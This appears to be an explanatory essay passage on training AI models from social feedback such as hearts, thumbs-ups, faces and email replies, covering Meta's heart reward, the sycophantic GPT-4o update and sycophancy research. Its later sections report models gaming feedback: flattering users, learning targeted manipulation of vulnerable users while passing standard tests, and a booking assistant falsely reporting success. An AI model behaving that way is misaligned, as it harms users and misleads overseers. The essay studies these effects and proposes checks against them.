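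The accurate model fails here because it starts from even odds, when two-thirds of the answers are good. With the right starting odds, it also gives 67%, and the inaccurate model gives 80%. Developers comparing audience models should therefore check both how well each one predicts the next vote and how well it estimates the quality of answers they have verified in some other way.

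## Whether a reward model should follow public or private answers

If only a minority of raters vote for the warmer answer in private, but an audience turns that into a majority, which answer wins depends on whether the company subtracts the audience's effect. Measuring the effect more precisely won't settle which answer should win, because it shows how far an audience moves people's votes but not whether it makes those votes better or worse.

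### Opinions people hide

The economist Timur Kuran supplied the terms used in the case for private answers. A person's private preference is what she would express without social pressure, and her public preference is what she conveys. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* notes that policymakers may use expressed opinion to inform their decisions. A company that trains a reward model on visible votes also relies on expressed opinion.

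*Acceptable Discourse* presents an economic model of this pressure, in which people falsify their preferences because opinions reveal values. They gain esteem from voicing the right opinion, but they also value being true to their own. The desire for esteem resembles the audience term in the previous section's formula.

People with unpopular views have the most reason to hide them. Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to a grieving user, and 35 of them find the warmer reply cloying. If 20 of those 35 vote for it anyway because a supervisor can see their votes, the company sees a vote of 85 to 15 instead of 65 to 35. The same reply wins, but the inferred gap between their scores grows from 0.62 to 1.73. The company may also conclude that hardly anyone wants a plainer chatbot, and never offer one.

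A model trained on public answers may also favor what people admire over what suits them. *PACIFIC* (2026) had a language model infer users' personality traits. The model was right 85.7% of the time when given their choices among abstract answers, but only 54.5% when given their stated preferences. From stated preferences, it identified every high score on a trait but at most 40% of low scores, such as a liking for routine over new experiences. The paper attributes this to RLHF teaching models to treat low scores as faults, though it did not test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, a model may keep suggesting new destinations to someone who is happy returning to the same hotel every year.

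Private answers have faults too. People may stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox Elster (1986) recalls in *The Market and the Forum*, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Similarly, a user who has only used curt chatbots may sincerely say that she doesn't want a warm one. Private votes can also be careless, selfish or prejudiced.

### Standards people display

Elster also made the best-known argument on the other side, which he calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) breaks it into two steps. First, a politician speaking in public can't defend a proposal by saying that it benefits him, so he has to appeal to an impartial principle, whether or not he believes it. Second, he looks opportunistic if he drops the principle when it stops serving him, and he may come to believe it because saying one thing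 and thinking another is uncomfortable.

Elster had doubts about his own argument. He thought that beliefs people adopt to escape discomfort are hardly their own, and that people are good at finding a theory of the common good that favors them.

Goodin (1995) argues in *Laundering preferences* that people hold several sets of preferences at once and express different ones in different roles, so the preferences they express can change even if their beliefs don't. In Thai villages, for example, observers found that people's votes on public works often differed from what they had said beforehand, and that the community's interests counted for more as the discussion went on. Goodin uses "laundering" to mean screening out some preferences. People often do this themselves, and he thinks officials may sometimes do it for them, for instance by ignoring desires that people wish they didn't have. If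 a smoker keeps trying to quit, his attempts are better evidence of what he wants than the fact that he smokes.

Suppose a student tells a chatbot he wants honest criticism of his essays, but mostly presses thumbs-up when it praises them. On Goodin's argument, the company should give his stated wish more weight than his ratings. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, would respect both what people choose and what they prefer, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. But the student may have said he wanted criticism only because it sounds mature. To test this, the company could offer him a "strict" setting and see whether he leaves it on.

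The evidence that publicity civilizes people is mixed. The Treiman experiments, in which people made fairer choices when they thought they were training an AI, are consistent with this effect. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies of activists and industry lobbyists who appealed to their own interests more in public than in private. Publicity also has drawbacks. Expert advisers at central banks were less likely to voice dissent when the bank would publish the minutes, and reasons meant for a wide audience can become shallow.

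Even if Elster is right, his argument gives little support for letting a supervisor see annotators' votes. It depends on people having to give reasons to an audience that expects impartial ones, and a list of thumbs-ups doesn't include any reasons. Philosophers had a similar dispute about secret ballots. John Stuart Mill wanted people to vote openly because he thought they owed the public an honest judgment. Jeremy Bentham preferred secrecy wherever openness would expose voters to somebody whose interests opposed the public's. An employer who can end an annotator's contract is more like the landlord Bentham's side worried about than the critical public Mill had in mind.

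### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

A self-driving car may one day have to choose between killing its passenger and killing several pedestrians. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about this choice, with 182 to 451 participants each. The ratings in the table run up to 100.

| Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|
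| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? | 19 |
| How likely are you to buy one that protects its passengers at all costs? | 50 |
| Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten people? | About 40 |
| How likely are you to buy a car under such a law? | 21 |
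| How likely are you to buy one without such a law? | 59 |

In one survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways to program a car. They typically gave the car that would kill its passenger to save ten people 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

People gave both answers in the same online surveys, to the same researchers, so the selfish answer was no more private than the generous one. An experiment that varied visibility might therefore find no audience effect to subtract. The answers differ because people were speaking first as citizens and then as buyers, and both can be sincere. Someone who doesn't know which of the eleven people she will be has a 9% chance of dying if the car sacrifices its passenger and a 91% chance if it doesn't, but a buyer knows she will be the passenger and is safer in a car that protects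 her.

A reward model trained on purchases would protect passengers, while one trained on moral judgments would sacrifice them to save pedestrians. Elster's essay explains why purchases are the wrong guide here. We let consumers have what they want to the extent that their options differ only in how they affect the consumer, but this choice also affects pedestrians, who are not buying anything and can reasonably object.

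But the moral judgments aren't decisive either, since participants mostly opposed making the rule they admired into law. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that such a law could increase deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers alone would kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars prevent 90% of the deaths in whatever share of traffic they replace. A law that cut the self-driving share from 60% to 20% would lead to 360 more deaths a year, probably far more than it prevented, because crashes that force this choice should be very rare. So a carmaker needs the moral judgment as evidence of how the car ought to behave in a crash, and the buyer's answer to help predict what will happen if it behaves that way.

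All of these answers were hypothetical, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues put participants in a virtual car and found that they generally spared as many people as possible. This suggests that the moral answers have some bearing on how people act, though no real lives were at stake in the simulator.

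### Whether there is a true answer to find

Both sides assume that a person has a private answer, which the company can either follow or override. Fridlund's view of smiles suggests that there may be no private answer behind feedback if it is something people do to each other rather than a report of how they feel.

A user might thank a chatbot for a train time that turns out to be wrong. Her thanks show that she regards the chatbot as having done her a favor and the conversation as finished. They aren't evidence that the time is right, because she hasn't checked it. A learner can't find out what she "really" thought of the time's accuracy by correcting for her courtesy, because she never formed an opinion about it.

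*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about paid annotators. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the user's instructions, and not whether they would enjoy it themselves. On this view, the aim is to learn a standard for good assistance rather than to recover anyone's "true reward function". An annotator who likes short answers may properly vote for a long one because her guidelines ask for thorough explanations. Subtracting the whole effect of her employer's presence from her vote could remove her respect for the guidelines along with her wish to please.

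Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish between what people say when asked, what would benefit them, and what they would favor after considering everyone. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories. Their answers are a good measure of their own immediate benefit, but not of what they would favor after considering the stories' authors.

Later experiments partly support the doubt about inner scores. Wu, whose participants rarely objected when the website swapped their choices, agrees with this critique. He cites earlier studies in which such swaps changed which faces people chose later and even how they intended to vote, so asking for a preference can alter it. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version of the same request a rating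 of 0. But they also think people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They look for opinions that persist over time and across rewordings, and that predict what people do. A private answer is worth recovering if it passes those tests, but otherwise the company has little reason to prefer it to the public answer.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on combining preferences, concludes that developers should look for a principled way to combine people's feedback instead of looking for a single true preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system. But people may still hide unpopular views when they negotiate in front of an audience, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive.

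Bentham reports that members of an 18th-century Polish council voted openly and then again in secret on the same question. A similar procedure might help a company, which could ask a panel to debate a standard, vote openly with reasons, and then vote in secret. If 80% support the standard openly and 45% in secret, the company has learned that support for it depends on pressure, and it can ask members privately what they object to.

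### Taste, fact and other people

The man who asked a chatbot to shorten a letter to a client gave one thumbs-up to a text that raises three different issues.

How stiff the letter sounds is largely a matter of taste, and he has to sign it, so his private opinion should normally decide. A company should try to correct for any politeness in his rating. Other people's public approval of warm letters is a poor reason to give him one. Cases like the student's are an exception, because the person would rather the chatbot followed a different standard.

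The payment date is a matter of fact. If it is May 3 on the invoice and May 13 in the letter, the letter is wrong even if every annotator approves of it both publicly and privately. Votes are only evidence of whether the date is right, so the company should check the invoice if it can. Otherwise it should use whichever votes, public or private, have been more accurate on answers with known errors. Those may well be the public ones, since people tend to work harder when they expect someone to check.

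If the letter misleads the client about the fee, that affects the client, who doesn't get to rate it. The man who does may be privately delighted with a misleading letter, and correcting his rating for politeness would only measure his delight more accurately. Here the company needs judgments that people are willing to defend with reasons, preferably to an audience that can't punish them. It should also hear from people in the client's position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators whom a harm would affect most directly, and giving some of them a veto, such as the writers of copyrighted stories.

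A company could forbid misleading letters and keep training on everyone's ratings. Goodin calls this rule an output filter and points out that the unwanted preferences still influence the choice among the remaining options. Users who enjoy misleading their clients would still reward the most misleading letter the rule allows. An input filter excludes their ratings on that point from the training data. The company can apply one only if it asks about tone, accuracy and fairness separately, because a single thumbs-up doesn't show which of them a user liked.

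## What happens when social reactions are used as rewards

A heart or a thumbs-up on a chatbot's message doesn't show what the user liked about it. Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts, and the results show what a model can learn from a social reaction. OpenAI has described a similar case with thumbs-ups, and other researchers have trained machines on people's faces, emails and complaints.

### Meta's hearts

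Users of the Meta AI chatbot could hold a finger on a message to react with a heart. They did so for about 0.1% of messages, often when they were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a reward partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Thumbs-ups were less strongly linked to continued use. Neither link shows that good answers caused people to stay, since enthusiastic people may both give hearts and come back.

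Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of .95 with the changes Meta had seen in how often real users gave hearts to those versions. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

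The researchers next trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. All three learned from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
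| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts therefore rose by 9.7% with the low weight, though this estimate is uncertain (95% interval about 1% to 19%), and by 28% with the high weight (19% to 37%).

Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would shrink the percentages without changing any prediction. By that formula, if the gap were the same for every prompt, annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts to the low-weight version about 52% of the time, and to the high-weight version about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it grew with the weight on hearts. Unsafe answers also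 became slightly more common, although Han and colleagues describe safety as largely maintained.

The most visible change was in tone. Both heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their messages stayed about the same length. They also ended messages with a follow-up question about half as often. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it replied each time with good wishes and "Bye!"

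### Why goodbyes earned hearts

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues attribute this to users' habit of leaving a heart as a goodbye, which would make the heart a ritual.

The ritual reading fits the rest of the results fairly well. A chatbot that earns hearts at the end of conversations gains by ending them, and follow-up questions prolong them. Hearts also rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are most likely to say goodbye to the chatbot as they would to a person.

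But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely as average to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% increases hearts by only about 2%, while the high-weight version got 28% more. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

There are also other explanations for the link between goodbyes and hearts:

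- A conversation that ends with a goodbye has probably gone better than one the user abandoned, so the heart may be an honest report on the whole conversation.
- Someone who has finished typing has a free moment to react.
- People who say goodbye to a chatbot may be the same people who give hearts.
- Users may simply enjoy warm messages, wherever they come in the conversation.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. When a user signals that they are done, the chatbot would randomly send a plain closing line ("Your letter is ready"), a warm line without a farewell, or a warm farewell. If people give hearts because the conversation went well or because they have a free moment, all three lines should earn about the same number. If they like warmth, both warm lines should earn more than the plain one. If the heart is part of a goodbye ritual, the farewell should earn more than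 the other warm line. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% in the share of messages that get hearts takes about 39,000 messages per group, which is a small number for Meta.

Han and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Developers could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two scores together. A model would then still be rewarded for saying goodbye when the user expects it, but not for saying it in reply to a greeting.

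### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update, a version of its GPT-4o model, that flattered people. OpenAI said the update also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The reward based on thumbs ratings was one of several changes, including others to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It does not estimate how much of the problem came from the ratings.

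Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so a good result partly reflected that training rather than an improvement in the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before release and went ahead based on the users' results.

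In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The simplest explanation for the feedback is that users liked what the model told them, and neither statement suggests that they were being polite to it or trying to impress anyone.

### Liking flattery and signaling approval

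Someone who presses thumbs-up because he enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant is honestly reporting that he liked the response. If he pressed it to be kind to the chatbot or to look like a good sport, the rating would be a social signal. The two cases need different remedies. Making ratings private can reduce signaling, but a model trained on completely private ratings would still learn to flatter people who like flattery.

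Most research on sycophancy finds that people like it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

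In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot got higher ratings for understanding (d = 0.54) and for making people feel valued (d = 0.73), but about the same rating for practical advice. This is some evidence that the higher ratings weren't just politeness, since people who were only being polite would probably have rated the advice higher too.

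In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Yet in an earlier version of the paper (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers higher for quality and trust, and said they were more likely to use the AI again.

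But more flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and giving money away, some after talking to an AI. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic by the researchers' measures, and a second version was told to be more so. People found the second version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again in a choice with real consequences, though that difference could be chance (p < .10).

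*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps reconcile these results. Naveed and Fain tested one model in four versions: an objective version instructed to put accuracy first, a baseline with no special instructions, and two versions instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

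Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Neither sycophantic version scored reliably higher than the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good across versions.

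So people seem to dislike a chatbot that is less agreeable than the ones they are used to, but don't seem to want one that is much more agreeable. If so, training on ratings would mainly stop developers from making chatbots franker, and wouldn't necessarily make chatbots ever more flattering. A reward model may still push a chatbot past the point users enjoy. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people minded the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. If they minded the tone, developers could change it without making the chatbot less accurate.

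None of these experiments varied who would see the ratings, so the ratings may partly reflect signaling as well as liking. A low rating for a chatbot that disagreed could even be mild retaliation, as on eBay. Researchers could test for signaling by repeating the visibility experiment described earlier with both chatbot styles and checking whether the sycophantic version's advantage shrinks when ratings are private.

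Even a sincere rating can be a poor guide to what is good for the person. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently reported feeling better after their conversations than people who used the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Some users also object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about it in about 9.5% of the user discussions it examined, while other users welcomed the validation. One complaint was that a chatbot's praise is useless if it praises everything.

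### Faces as rewards

Some researchers tried to have AI learn from people's facial expressions instead of button presses. If smiles are often messages to an audience, this should be difficult, and three projects from 2018 to 2020 show what the difficulties were.

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to train a program that draws simple sketches of cats, crabs and other things. In a pilot with seven people, sketches that made viewers look amused or content got higher ratings, and sketches that made them frown got lower ones. The researchers then recorded 28 people by webcam as they looked at 334 sketches, and trained the program to draw what it predicted would produce more smiles and fewer frowns. It learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. When 79 other people compared sketches, they preferred the retrained program's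 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times (62% to 38%).

The evidence for this improvement is good because the final test used people's choices instead of more smiles. But the smiles were unreliable. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and one person beamed at a scribble. People's expressions also changed as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean something different by the end of a session.

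*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing audience effects. The researchers filmed visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam as they trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. They falsely told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, and showed some a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of the friends or relatives training in the same room.

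Visitors exaggerated their expressions, especially around the mouth, if they believed their faces counted. The leaderboard also made faces more expressive, and its effect may have been larger. A neural network was then used to predict from each two-second clip whether the person had pressed the good key or the bad one. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
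|---|---|---|
| Not told that faces would count | 66% | 73% |
| Told that faces would count | 70% | 78% |

Believing that their faces counted didn't noticeably change how often people pressed the keys. Similarly, in the smiling experiments, company changed people's faces but not their ratings. People who meant their faces as feedback produced clearer feedback, which shows that a social signal can be easier to learn from than a spontaneous reaction, provided the learner knows what the person is trying to convey.

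Li and colleagues trained agents afterwards by replaying the recorded games and replacing each keypress with the network's guess from the person's face. With guesses from the first three groups, the agents did only a little better than with random feedback. With guesses from the group that had both the leaderboard and the instruction, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct.

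Those visitors all knew they were teaching. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted reactions from people who weren't. They paid 17 people in proportion to the earnings of a simulated taxi, which gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a machine might learn from them. (They still knew about the camera, so they were not without an audience.)

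Cui and colleagues trained a network to work out from people's faces which event they had just seen, using events whose value was already known. They did this rather than assume that a smile means approval, because it can also mean amusement or frustration, and they cite the view of facial expressions as tools for social influence. The network ranked the three events reliably better than chance. Six of the researchers tried the same task by eye, and only one clearly beat chance. In live sessions with ten new people, the taxi did better than a random driver nine times.

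Of the three, this method is the most useful for developers who use thumbs or hearts. The learner measures what a reaction means before treating it as a reward, without needing a theory of why people smile. This is similar to giving raters answers of known quality to find out how generous they are. The weakness is that a reaction's meaning may change with the situation. For example, people who stand to earn money from a taxi have a reason to smile at a passenger, but chatbot users don't have that reason to smile.

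Related work has since moved to signals that people have less control over. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) decoded people's brain activity and used it to train a simulated robot arm to pick up objects and move them around obstacles. The arm did about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-written reward. Brain activity is harder to fake than a smile, but an audience could still change what people feel.

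### Corrections and complaints

Chatbots usually can't see their users' faces, but they can be trained on the emotion in users' replies. *NARLE* (Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) did this with an assistant that schedules meetings by email. A pleased reply gave the assistant a reward of +1, an annoyed reply −1 and a neutral reply 0. Because an email may express anger about something else, a filter first picked out the sentences about the assistant's task.

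In this experiment, the researchers inserted artificial emotions into customers' emails, which let them control how many were wrong. In one test, the assistant reached about 70% accuracy even when only 15% of emails contained any feedback. When a third of that feedback was wrong, the assistant learned more slowly and its final accuracy was nearly 10 percentage points lower.

Like annotators' slips, these random errors weaken the reward but don't reverse it, whereas courtesy can. Suppose users thank the assistant for 60% of its correct actions and 70% of the mistakes it apologizes for charmingly, and complain about the rest. If thanks count as +1 and complaints as −1, correct actions average +0.2 and mistakes followed by a charming apology average +0.4, so the assistant learns to make mistakes and apologize.

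Real chat logs are also noisy because fewer than half of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If a developer trained on all of them, more than half of the data would teach the model to apply one person's wishes to everyone. A user who wants his pasta recipe vegan is being honest, so making his feedback private wouldn't help. The developer could use his complaint to improve that conversation or to personalize the chatbot for him, and keep it out of the reward model that serves everyone.

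Some corrections are wrong. In the discussions mentioned above, users complained that ChatGPT accepted their corrections whether or not they were right. Training that treats every correction as proof of a mistake would make this worse by rewarding the chatbot for giving in. Naveed and Fain's baseline shows that an ordinary chatbot already gives in often. Developers can counter this by adding conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, and rewarding the chatbot when it politely keeps its answer.

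### Checks for a trained model

Social reactions may well contain useful information, and a developer who trains on them can look for side effects afterwards. The most informative approach is to train several versions of the model that differ only in how much weight the reactions get, as Meta did.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviors rise with the reward? | Count goodbyes, praise, apologies, exclamation marks and questions in each version | A behavior keeps growing with the weight, including where it makes no sense |
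| Does accuracy move with it? | Ask questions with known answers, once neutrally and once with a user who insists on a wrong answer | Reactions improve while accuracy stays flat or falls |
| Are the gains in sociable conversations? | Compare reactions separately for companionship, advice, coding, factual questions and so on | Nearly all the gain comes from companionship and small talk |
| Do a few users get different treatment? | Test the model with vulnerable or easily pleased users, not just typical ones | Harmful answers appear only for them |
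| Does approval last? | Ask again after the user has had time to use the answer | Ratings fall once people know how things turned out |
| Does anything outside the reward agree? | Use expert reviews and measures that played no part in training | Only the rewarded measure improves |

Researchers can count only the behaviors they think to look for. Meta's researchers noticed the stray goodbyes partly by reading conversations, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in its numbers. People should therefore read a random sample of responses from each version, without knowing which version wrote them, and list the differences before anyone starts counting.

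The accuracy check needs both general-knowledge questions and questions asked under pressure. All four of Naveed and Fain's versions got 53% or 54% right on a standard test of general knowledge, so that test alone would not have revealed the collapse under pressure. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 questions for each version.

Separating reactions by type of conversation takes far more data because reactions are rare. Meta's 28% increase had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with a million messages per version. If one type of conversation made up 5% of those messages, it would produce only about 50 hearts without heart training, and the margin of error on the same increase would be about 42 points. Smaller companies may have to combine types into two groups, sociable and practical.

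Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful answers, while behaving well with everyone else. One model told a recovering heroin addict to take a small hit before a stressful evening. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change. Adding safety training or filtering the data with another model helped in some cases, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the results show that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does in practice.

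The same experiments show why developers should ask users for a second rating later. A booking assistant learned to report success when the reservation system had failed, because the user gave a thumbs-up before finding out. The user sincerely believed that the table was booked and wasn't giving the thumbs-up out of flattery or courtesy. A second rating on the evening of the dinner would have been very different.

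A gain confined to sociable conversations may be acceptable, because someone who talks to a chatbot for company may want the warmth that users reward with hearts. In that case, the developer can keep the heart reward for those conversations and remove it from the ones where the user needs a correct answer.
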